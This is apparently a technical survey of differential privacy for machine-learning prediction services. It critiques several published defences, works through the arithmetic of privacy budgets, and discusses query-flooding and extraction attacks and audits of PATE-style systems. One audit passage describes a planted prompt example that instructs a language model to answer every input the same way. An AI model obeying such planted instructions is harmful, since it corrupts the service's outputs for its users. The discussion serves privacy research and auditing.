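Dwork and Feldman (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Prediction*, define a guarantee for services that let users query a model but not download it. Two training sets are neighbours if they differ in one record. The whole sequence of queries and answers must satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy however the queries are chosen, even if each one depends on earlier answers.

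Their analysis focuses on a single answer. *PAC learning with stable and private predictions* (2019) studies the same single-query version, in which privacy is measured with respect to the training data, not the input. One way to achieve this privacy is to combine models trained on separate parts of the data, as in the example above and in PATE.

In private training, the provider adds noise while fitting the model, so that the model itself satisfies differential privacy. Nothing calculated from the model afterward can weaken the guarantee, a property called post-processing, so the provider can answer unlimited queries with exact scores or even publish the model. *Auditing Private Prediction* (Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with private prediction, where the provider trains ordinary models and adds noise only to their answers.

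Private prediction gives a weaker guarantee than private training but can need much less data. Dwork and Feldman consider a classifier that learns a cut-off point on a scale with N possible values. With δ = 0, the number of examples needed for private training grows with log N. If some cut-off fits the data perfectly, about 3,600 examples are enough for a single private prediction with ε = 0.1 and an expected error of about 11%, regardless of N.

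This advantage disappears if the service must answer queries forever. *Private Everlasting Prediction* (2023) proves that a service that does so privately, using only its original training set, can be converted into a private training method that needs no more examples than the service does. The paper avoids this result by letting the service learn from the queries too, so it must also protect the privacy of the people who send them.

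### Score vectors as neighbours

In *One Parameter Defense*, Ye, Shen and colleagues (2022) use differential privacy to disguise a model's scores. They adapt Dwork and Feldman's definition by replacing "with respect to dataset S" with "with respect to model F". They state that the method protects confidence vectors rather than the training data, because attackers can't access the training data directly and have to work from the scores.

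The method has three steps:

1. Sort the confidences and divide the range from 0 to 1 at the midpoints between adjacent ones. In the running example, the sorted confidences are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, and the midpoints are 0.1675 and 0.455.
2. Replace each confidence with one of five evenly spaced values from its interval, chosen at random with a preference for values near the true one.
3. Multiply the chosen values by ε/2 and apply the softmax, so that the answer sums to one.

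Ye and colleagues' method never changes the order of the classes. In their first theorem, they state that one answer about k classes satisfies kε-differential privacy, but the proof uses a very narrow definition of neighbours. Two score vectors are neighbours only if each pair of adjacent confidences has the same sum in both. The proof needs this condition because those sums determine the midpoints, which in turn determine the values the method can return.

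If a neighbour's lowest confidence is higher by t, the next lowest must be lower by t, the one after that higher by t, and so on. With an odd number of classes, these changes add up to t. Confidences must sum to one, so t must be zero, and each vector's only neighbour is itself. The theorem therefore does not guarantee any protection in the running example, which has three classes.

With ten classes, neighbours exist but are often almost identical. A confident prediction has nine confidences close to zero, and a t larger than the tiny gaps between them would change their order.

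The two-class case is more meaningful, because any two vectors with the same top class are neighbours. But the proof has a gap even there. It relies on a standard result that requires the weighting in step 2 to have finite sensitivity, and the weighting uses one divided by the distance to the true confidence, a value that grows without limit as the distance approaches zero.

Ye and colleagues also state that the whole sequence of answers is kε-private, although their proof covers only one answer. They acknowledge that repeated queries may reveal the original vector, and propose a limit on repeats. If each answer has a privacy loss of 0.1 and the total may not exceed 1, their formula allows 163 repeats, whereas adding the losses allows ten. The formula compares upper bounds on an average loss, which do not limit the worst-case loss that ε measures.

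Repeating a query can reveal the scores exactly, although Ye and colleagues do not describe such an attack. An attacker who knows ε can undo the softmax and find the gaps between the chosen values. In the running example, the smallest possible gap between the values for C and B is one-fifth of the first midpoint, or 0.0335. The smallest gap between B and A is one-fifth of the distance between the midpoints, or 0.0575. These gaps give both midpoints, which determine all three confidences because the confidences sum to one. If the five values in each interval were equally likely, the attacker would need about 38 queries on average to see both gaps.

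A guarantee about scores could also protect training records if every score vector were a neighbour of every other, because changing a training record can only replace one score vector with another. The randomised response proposed by Rahimian and colleagues works this way for labels, because its ε applies to any two true labels and therefore to any two training sets. Under the One Parameter Defense, too few score vectors are neighbours for this argument to apply.

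In Ye and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, the defence reduced the accuracy of one membership inference attack from 65.6% to 50.1%. But it leaves every label unchanged, so the gap attack, which guesses that correctly classified records are members, would still work as well as before. Its accuracy would be 58.8%, because the model was 99.1% accurate on its training data and 81.6% on test data. Li and Zhang (2021), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, likewise found that their label-only attacks could get past most of the defences they tested.

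### Labels near a decision boundary

*BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019) describes a boundary differentially private layer designed to protect the model itself from extraction. The layer works on a classifier with two classes. Attackers learn most from inputs close to the decision boundary, so the layer randomly flips the labels of inputs within a chosen distance of it. Inputs outside this zone get their true labels.

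The guarantee concerns any two inputs in the zone. Given the two labels that the service returned, the odds that the two true labels are the same must lie between e^(−ε) and e^ε. To achieve this, the layer flips each label with probability

1/2 − √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε)

At ε = 0.01, the square root is 0.1421 and the denominator is 4.0201, so the probability is 46.5%. Xian, Hong and Ding (2022) quote the same formula in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* but give 48%. Leaving out the 2 in the exponent gives 47.5%, which may explain the difference.

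This ε isn't comparable with the usual one. If the neighbours were the two possible true labels of one input, the probability ratio would be 0.535/0.465, or about 1.15, and each answer would have ε = 0.14, fourteen times the stated value.

If each repeat of a query got a new random flip, an attacker could find the true label by majority vote, with 95% confidence after about 540 repeats and 99% after about 1,080. The original design prevents this by storing the answer to each sensitive query and returning it whenever the same input is submitted again. *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2022), the journal version, keeps the stored answers and extends the method to more than two classes.

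Zheng and colleagues' inequality covers only two answers at a time, so it doesn't support their claim that an attacker can't locate the boundary within the zone "no matter how many queries" the attacker sends. As with other noise fixed for each input, the attacker can send slightly altered copies of an input instead of repeating it, provided the copies all stay on the same side of the boundary.

The claim would hold if the flip probability were exactly one half, because the returned labels would then contain no information. Xian and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an attacker who fits a model to such labels by minimising its error can't distinguish the true boundary from an alternative. They give the boundary layer as an example, but they set its flip probability to one half. At 46.5%, the labels are still correct more often than not, and enough of them will reveal the true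 boundary.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2020) report in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* that they defeated the layer by duplicating queries and averaging the answers. Because the original layer stores its answers, the attack as described works only if storage is removed or the queries differ slightly. Their criticism that the design has no rule for setting the privacy budget applies either way.

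The layer gives no guarantee for training records. Changing one record could move the boundary far enough to take an input out of the zone. The service's probability of returning the wrong label for that input would then fall from 46.5% to 0, which no finite ε allows when δ = 0.

### If the attacker learns the scores exactly

The table shows how each guarantee is affected if an attacker learns that an input's true scores are exactly (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). For the boundary layer, the example instead assumes that the model has two classes and the scores reveal the true label.

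| Guarantee | What counts as neighbours | Effect of learning the scores exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Private training | Training sets that differ in one record | None, because the provider could have published the scores |
| Private prediction | Training sets that differ in one record | Broken or used up, if one record could have changed the scores |
| One Parameter Defense | Score vectors with the same adjacent sums | Nothing to break with three classes; broken or used up with two |
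| Boundary layer | True labels of two inputs in the zone, the same or different | Broken, if the input is in the zone |

For the boundary layer, one known label is enough to exceed the privacy limit. If a second input in the zone gets the same label, the odds that the true labels match are 1.15, when ε = 0.01 allows at most 1.01.

Whether private prediction prevents an attacker from recovering the true scores depends largely on how precise the recovery must be. In the example with 1,000 models, each answer has Laplace noise with scale 0.01 and a privacy loss of 0.1. Averaging four answers estimates the confidence in A with a standard error of 0.007, for a total privacy loss of at most 0.4. That is precise enough for most purposes, including training a surrogate, but not to detect the effect of a single training record, which can change the confidence by only 0.001. To start detecting such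 a change, the attacker would need a standard error of about 0.0005, which takes about 800 answers. Their privacy losses add up to 80, which is too high for the guarantee to provide any meaningful protection.

### From recovered scores to a broken guarantee

It is tempting to conclude that if an attacker has recovered the scores, the privacy guarantee must be broken. The argument needs three premises:

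1. The attacker recovered the scores from the service's answers.
2. The guarantee, at its stated ε and δ, covers all the answers that the attacker used.
3. With some neighbouring secret, the service would almost certainly have had different scores, and the attacker's estimate is precise enough to show the difference.

If all three are true and δ is small, the attacker can reliably distinguish two neighbours. A small ε rules this out, so the proof or the implementation must contain a mistake.

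A differential-privacy guarantee covers only the mechanism's outputs, so it does not protect scores taken from a stolen log file. Averaging attacks usually get around the guarantee by combining more answers than it covers. A guarantee of ε = 0.1 for one answer still holds for that answer after the attacker has collected 10,000, but it does not guarantee ε = 0.1 for all of them together. A provider who advertises it that way is making a false claim, even though the theorem is correct.

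People most often overlook the third premise. With private training, the randomness is already in the model, so a neighbouring training set could have produced the same scores with nearly the same probability. With private prediction, the attacker's error may be larger than the effect of any one record. The attack on PATE's vote counts described earlier exposed information about the person in the query, whom the guarantee didn't cover.

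Recovered scores can also help an attacker draw conclusions about someone whose record was in the training data. Suppose a model predicts from Bob's age and habits that he probably has heart disease. Differential privacy allows this prediction if the model would make nearly the same one without Bob's record. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that if everything an attacker learns from a data release counted as a privacy violation, so would the discovery that smoking causes cancer. Experts on differential privacy defended the same distinction in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, a response to a paper about the 2020 US census.

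Bob may still reasonably object to the prediction, but he would need a different kind of protection, such as a limit on who may query the model about him.

### Other guarantees proposed in 2026

*Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) protects the input. An input has (R, α)-robust privacy if, with probability at least 1 − α, every other input within distance R of it gets the same label. An attacker who sees one label and has to choose between the true input and another input within that distance is then right at most 50% + α/2 of the time, or 50.5% for α = 0.01. The service achieves this with randomised smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies described in the previous section.

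One test of the method used a model that predicts whether a patient is high-risk. An attacker who knew everything about a patient except their age tried to work out the age from the label. Without protection, the range of ages consistent with a high-risk label had a median length of 23.5 years. With the strongest smoothing it was 30.0 years, but the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 84.2%.

The method did better against model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs a typical image of a class. On a face classifier, it reduced the attack's success rate from 73% to 4%. At a setting where the attack succeeded 21% of the time, the classifier was 98.4% accurate, while one trained with differential privacy was 61.7% accurate at a similar attack success rate. This comparison shows which defence works better against this attack, but it does not test the guarantee of private training. That guarantee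 limits the influence of each training record, and a typical face can be learned from many photographs without depending much on any one of them. Jin and colleagues state that their method does not prevent model extraction.

Zhu and colleagues also protect training data, but on average rather than in the worst case. Their approach, PAC privacy, assumes that the service chose its training set at random. It limits the mutual information between that choice and the answers, which is how much the answers reduce an attacker's uncertainty about the choice on average. The service creates 128 overlapping training sets, with each record in half of them, and secretly picks one. It trains a model on every set and adds more noise when the models disagree more about a query.

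The service returns only labels, because scores vary more between the models and would need more noise. After each answer, it calculates what an ideal attacker would believe about the secret choice and adjusts the noise for the next query. On CIFAR-10, the labels were 87.8% accurate, and the theory limits the success rate of any membership inference attack to 51.08% after a million queries.

That limit depends on what the attacker knew beforehand. Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows all 128 sets but has no outside information about which one the service used. Knowing whether a particular person is in the set rules out half of the remaining sets. Knowing this for ten people would usually identify the set, and therefore everyone else in it, before the attacker sent any queries. Differential privacy doesn't have this weakness, because its guarantee for one record holds even if the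 attacker knows all the others.

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) extends the approach to models that generate text. It also defines privacy by how hard the secret is to infer under an assumed data distribution, so its guarantee depends on that assumption.

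## How repeated answers use up a privacy budget

A differential-privacy guarantee for one answer weakens as the service gives more answers, because each answer adds a little evidence about the secret. Composition rules describe how these losses add up. For Gaussian noise, they match the arithmetic of averaging exactly, so a provider can calculate what an attacker gains from each repeated answer.

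### Adding up the losses

If each answer satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε and δ = 0, M answers use at most Mε of the privacy budget, because the factors of e^ε multiply to at most e^(Mε). If δ is positive, the values of δ add up too. Zhang (2026), in *From One Query to Many*, a survey of privacy accounting for language models that look up documents, notes that this rule holds even if each query depends on earlier answers.

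This basic rule assumes that every answer gives the strongest possible evidence for the same training set. In practice, some noisy answers give evidence against it, so the real total is usually smaller.

Gaussian noise has an exact rule, which uses a different measure of privacy. A mechanism satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if its outputs under two neighbours are at least as hard to tell apart as draws from two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and μ. An attacker who considers both neighbours equally likely then guesses correctly with probability at most Φ(μ/2). *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) describes a μ of up to 0.5 as reasonable protection and a μ of 6 or more as almost no guarantee. The attacker's maximum success rate is 60% at μ = 0.5 and 99.9% at μ = 6.

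If the exact answer has sensitivity Δ and the noise has standard deviation σ, one answer has

μ = Δ/σ

The squares of μ add up across answers, as *Fully Node-Private Gradient Descent* (2026) states in its summary of the theory. M answers with the same μ therefore have a total of √M·μ, so 100 answers use ten times as much of the budget as one. *Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2022) proves that the squares add up in the same way when the attacker chooses both the queries and their budgets along the way.

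The square root comes from averaging. As shown earlier, averaging M answers to one input loses no information and leaves an error of σ/√M. Giving M answers is therefore equivalent to giving one answer with less noise, and

σ/√M = Δ / (total μ)

To halve the error that remains after averaging, an attacker has to double the total μ, so averaging still uses up the privacy budget.

The service described earlier reports the average confidence of 1,000 models, and one training record can change the answer by at most 0.001. To allow 100 answers with a total μ of 0.5, the provider needs noise with σ = 0.02. An attacker who uses all 100 answers on one input and averages them gets an error of 0.002. A service that allowed only one answer could have used noise of 0.002, so the attacker gains nothing by repeating the query. However, a customer with 100 different inputs gets ten times as much noise in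 each answer as the single-answer service would add.

The exact rule also gives a more accurate estimate for the earlier example with Laplace noise, where 800 answers at ε = 0.1 added up to 80. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* shows that many small privacy losses together behave like the loss from Gaussian noise. In this example the total μ is about 2.8, which allows a correct guess about 92% of the time. That is poor protection, but a total ε of 80 would allow a nearly certain guess.

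This saving almost disappears when each answer has a large ε. For 100 answers at ε = 1, Zhang calculates that the tightest general bound on the total ε is about 83.5, compared with 100 from simple addition, with a total δ of one in a million. At ε = 2, the bound is 199.6 instead of 200. Many of the systems in the survey report an ε of 5 to 10 per answer, so simple addition is practically the best general bound for them.

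### One noise level, two secrets

The total depends on which secret Δ refers to. In PATE, teacher models trained on separate data vote on each query. If there were 250 teachers and each count had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 40 votes, releasing the whole noisy histogram 100 times for one input would reveal clearly how the teachers voted, because averaging would reduce the standard error of each count to 4 votes.

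Changing one training record can move one vote from one class to another. Two counts then change by 1 each, so Δ is √2 and each release has a μ of √2/40, or 0.035. The total μ for 100 releases is 0.35, which means an attacker can correctly guess whether the record was present at most 57% of the time. The record is still well protected even though the scores are exposed.

*One-Shot Private Confidence Regions via Resampling* (2026) gives the formula for converting μ to the usual parameters:

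δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

For μ = 0.35 and δ = 10⁻⁵, ε is about 1.4. It would take 28,800 releases to raise μ to 6.

If the votes themselves are the secret, any two histograms count as neighbours. All 250 votes could move from one class to another, which makes Δ about 354. The same 100 releases then have a total μ of 88, which is too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. To reduce μ to 0.5, the provider would need to add so much noise that the average of the 100 releases would still be off by about 707 votes per count, when only 250 teachers vote.

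The same happens with any score that the service wants to both report and hide. A single confidence score lies between 0 and 1, so Δ is 1, and a total μ of 0.5 means an error of 2 after averaging. Always guessing 0.5 is off by at most 0.5, so a small total budget for the scores themselves makes the answers useless.

PATE returns only the winning label, which can't reveal more than the noisy histogram it comes from. But Wang, Schuster and colleagues recovered most of the vote counts from these labels before the privacy budget for training records ran out. They argue against a stricter limit on queries because it would also hurt people training a student model.

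### Reconstruction from too many accurate answers

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that no choice of noise avoids this accumulation. In their setting, a database holds one secret bit for each of n people, and an attacker can ask how many people in any chosen group have a 1. If every answer is off by much less than √n, the attacker can reconstruct nearly the whole database from roughly n(log n)² random queries by finding a list of bits consistent with all the answers.

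Asghar and Kaafar, who attacked the Australian census tool, cite the informal version of this principle: "overly accurate estimates of too many statistics completely destroys privacy". Storing answers does not help because the queries all differ.

The composition rule, which sets how much noise privacy requires, gives nearly the same threshold. One person changes each count by at most 1, so n answers with a total μ of 0.5 need noise of 2√n. For 10,000 people that is 200, and Dinur and Nissim's attack works when the errors are well below 100. The budget therefore guards against a real risk, since noise far below what it requires allows reconstruction, at least when attackers can ask about arbitrary groups. A classifier's customers can't choose groups of training records, so the attack doesn't carry over directly to class scores.

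### Auditing private prediction

An auditor attacks a private mechanism to measure how much it leaks. The measured loss is a lower bound on the true privacy loss, and the privacy proof gives an upper bound. If the measured loss exceeds the proven bound, the proof or the code contains a mistake. If it is far below, either the attack is weak or the proven bound is looser than necessary.

Chadha and colleagues carried out the first audits of private prediction. They tested PATE and three relatives:

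- In CaPC, each teacher belongs to a separate organisation with its own fixed data.
- In PromptPATE, each teacher is a language model with training examples in its prompt, in these tests just one.
- In Private-kNN, the training records most similar to the query vote with their own labels.

Their adversaries compare a service trained with one extra or altered record to one trained without that change. One uses an ordinary record and sends the same query repeatedly. Another also repeats a query but plants a mislabelled record to make the difference easier to see. The last also plants a record but sends only natural queries, such as ordinary test images.

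The audit of PATE on handwritten digits used 250 teachers and noise of 40 votes, as in the worked example, and 1,000 queries. One answer leaks so little that the audit needed about 100 million trials per query. Retraining the teachers for each trial was impossible, so the researchers estimated the distribution of the votes and drew simulated votes from it.

With repeated queries, PATE leaked the least relative to its exact privacy loss, CaPC leaked more, and PromptPATE leaked the most. PATE assigns records to teachers at random, so an attacker can't be sure that a planted record will change a vote. A PromptPATE teacher with a single example is easy to influence, and PromptPATE's measured leakage came close to the maximum.

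Natural queries leaked much less in all four systems. The teachers agree on many ordinary inputs, where one vote hardly matters, and it is hard to plant a record that changes a teacher's vote on many different inputs. PATE's leakage was negligible. PromptPATE still leaked significantly, because a planted example can contain an instruction for the language model to give the same answer to every input. Chadha and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks might find more leakage from natural queries.

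For PATE, CaPC and PromptPATE, they also calculated the exact loss for the vote counts in the attack. It was lower than the usual theoretical bound in every case, so the bound could be tightened. The gap was also large for Private-kNN, where the theory does not account for how much the voters agree. These comparisons are sounder than the ε values in the paper's charts, because the audit measures Rényi differential privacy, a related definition whose losses can simply be added over many queries, and they point out that the conversion to ε is not valid for lower bounds.

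They suggest storing answers to limit the leakage from repeated queries. Returning a stored answer releases no new information, so it uses none of the privacy budget. Slightly altered copies of an input still get new answers, which use up the budget.

### Query flooding and adaptive budgets

Two 2020 papers with some authors in common attacked services that used the same privacy budget for every answer. *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) combined averaging with the equation-solving attack on logistic regression described earlier. The attacker repeats each query many times, averages the answers and solves for the parameters.

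They tested the attack on the boundary layer described earlier, which randomly flips labels near the decision boundary. With 1,000 queries, the copies agreed with the original on 61% to 67% of test inputs across the three datasets. With 20,000 queries, they agreed on 88% for every dataset. The layer's original design stores its answers, so repeating an identical query would not have helped. The paper also reports attacks on linear regression models, but those models had no defence, so those results are not evidence that averaging defeats noise.

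Yan and colleagues made the attack adaptive. The attacker tests whether the noise looks Gaussian or Laplace, calculates a 95% confidence interval for each true answer, and keeps doubling the number of repeats until the intervals are narrow enough. Against the boundary layer with ε = 1, the copies of logistic regressions and small neural networks agreed with the originals more than 80% of the time on all four datasets.

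Both groups blame the constant budget and propose changing it from query to query. Li and colleagues sort queries into random groups, choose new noise levels for each group, and add noise to both the inputs and the outputs. In their tests, this reduced agreement to about 50%, no better than guessing between two classes, while the service remained about 86% accurate.

Changing the noise level does not in itself prevent averaging. If answer i has a privacy parameter μᵢ, an attacker who knows the noise levels can give the less noisy answers more weight. The error is then

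Δ / √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ_M²)

The total μ depends only on the sum under the root, which grows without limit unless later answers become much noisier. For example, if the second answer has twice the noise of the first, the third three times, and so on, the total μ never exceeds about 1.28 times that of the first answer. But the hundredth answer then has 100 times the original noise. A service that draws fresh noise for each answer therefore can't keep answering indefinitely with a finite budget and constant accuracy.

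The guarantee from Li and colleagues adds up the budgets for the model's features, not for its answers, so it doesn't limit the total budget used by repeated answers. Their 50% figure may also reflect a weak attack, because solving equations exactly is very sensitive to noise. An attacker could instead train an ordinary classifier on the labels, 86% of which are correct.

Yan and colleagues tie the budget to an estimate of how much the user has already learned. A monitor compares the queries and answers with the training data and produces a running leakage score L. With a limit L_t and a total budget ε, the next answer gets

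εᵢ = √(p(L_t − L)), where p = 9ε²/(4L_t³)

The constant p makes the area under the curve equal to ε. For example, if the limit is 10 and ε is 20/3, the curve falls from 1 at the start to 0.71 halfway to the limit and 0 at the limit. In the full algorithm, the service recalculates p from the remaining budget before each answer.

As εᵢ approaches zero, the probability that the boundary layer flips a label approaches one half, and labels near the boundary become uninformative. The defence kept the copies' accuracy between 50% and 60%. After 20,000 queries, the service was 84% to 96% accurate, depending on the total budget.

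As explained earlier, the boundary layer's ε isn't comparable with the usual ε. Yan and colleagues concede that their defence mainly slows the attack. They also leave collusion between users to future work, although their threat model allows for it.

### Paying for each token

Language models use up a privacy budget faster than classifiers because a single reply contains hundreds of tokens, and each token is a separate release. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* describes how this affects PMixED, which trains several models on separate parts of the private data. For each token, PMixED moves every model's probabilities towards those of a public model, then averages them. When a fixed budget must cover more tokens, each token gets less of it, and the output moves closer to the public model's.

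The paper compares its own method, which adds noise only where models trained on different subsets disagree, with PMixED. At the same limit on membership inference, PMixED kept at most 56% of the benefit of training on private text, and this fell to between 1% and 3% by a million tokens. The paper's method kept 98% at every length from 100 to a million tokens. The comparison somewhat favors the paper's method, because it relies on PAC privacy, which assumes that the attacker has no outside information about the chosen subset.

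Protection against membership inference also did not stop the model from repeating what it had memorised. In one test, an attacker could not tell whether a planted phrase was in the training subset, but the service still produced the phrase, about equally often either way.

Other methods conserve the privacy budget by drawing on it only for difficult answers. *Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (2026) describes a noisy majority-vote predictor whose total privacy loss grows with the square root of the number of hard queries, rather than of all queries. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) applies a similar idea to choosing among a language model's candidate replies. The privacy loss depends on how many candidates the service has to examine, and the service stops when the accumulated loss reaches the total budget.

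Much recent work concerns models that retrieve private documents to answer a question. The privacy guarantee in this work usually protects a document in the collection rather than a training record. *DP-Fusion* (2025) protects only the sensitive words in a document that the model paraphrases.

Zhang divides retrieval systems by when they use their privacy budget. Some use it on each reply, so 100 replies at ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁴ add up to ε = 1,000 and δ = 0.01. Others use it once to create a synthetic version of the collection, and can then give any number of replies without using more. But details missing from the synthetic version are unavailable to every later query.

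*Private-RAG* (2025) gives each document its own privacy budget and stops retrieving the document once that budget is used up. ScoreShield (2026), a method for releasing similarity scores privately, notes that this approach answered around 100 queries with a total ε of 10. According to Zhang, the reported setting allowed each document to contribute to only one reply. An attacker who repeated a question would therefore not get a second noisy answer based on the same documents, but other users who needed those documents would not get one either.

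### What a provider should state

Customers cannot tell from an ε or μ alone how well a service protects anyone. Suppose the service that averages 1,000 models uses noise of 0.02, allows 100 answers per account and has 400 accounts. The provider could truthfully describe it in three ways.

| What the figure covers | Answers | Total μ | Best chance of guessing whether a record was used | Error after averaging |
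|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 0.05 | 51% | 0.02 |
| One account | 100 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.002 |
| All accounts together | 40,000 | 10 | over 99.99% | 0.0001 |

The μ calculated for one account measures a training record's protection only if users do not share their answers. If 144 accounts pool their answers, μ reaches 6. A single budget shared by all users avoids this problem, but one user can use it up and leave none for the others.

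The provider also has to say whom the guarantee protects. Zhang gives the example of a patient with 20 records in a system that protects single documents with ε = 10. The general bound on the patient's ε is 200. If δ is positive, the bound can become meaningless with even fewer documents. With δ = 10⁻⁴, someone with only two documents has a bound whose δ is above 2, although a probability can't exceed 1.

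The guarantee must cover everything that users can see, including citations and retrieved passages. If a system shows a private document word for word, δ must be at least the probability of showing it, whatever the value of ε.

Finally, customers need to know what happens when the budget runs out. PATE stops answering. *LAPRAS* (2026), a system for database queries, prepares answers in advance for the queries it expects, and uses the rest of its budget on unexpected ones until it has to refuse them. The timing of a refusal can leak information if the amount of budget each answer uses depends on private data. Similarly, Chadha and colleagues point out that PATE's data-dependent privacy loss may reveal something about the training records, so the provider has to add noise to this figure before publishing it.

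Privacy losses accumulate even if a new budget starts every month. If the training data stay the same, a monthly μ of 0.5 becomes 1.7 after a year, and the attacker's best success rate rises from 60% to 81%.

A provider can avoid using up its privacy budget by training a student model on public data labeled with the private answers, then serving the student instead. Zhu and colleagues trained a student this way with 210,000 private labels for ImageNet pictures. It was 91.9% accurate on CIFAR-10, and in theory membership inference succeeds at most 50.49% of the time, however many queries the student answers. The 50.49% limit comes from PAC privacy, so it depends on the same assumption about outside information. The method also requires suitable public data. Like a privately trained model, the student can return exact scores.
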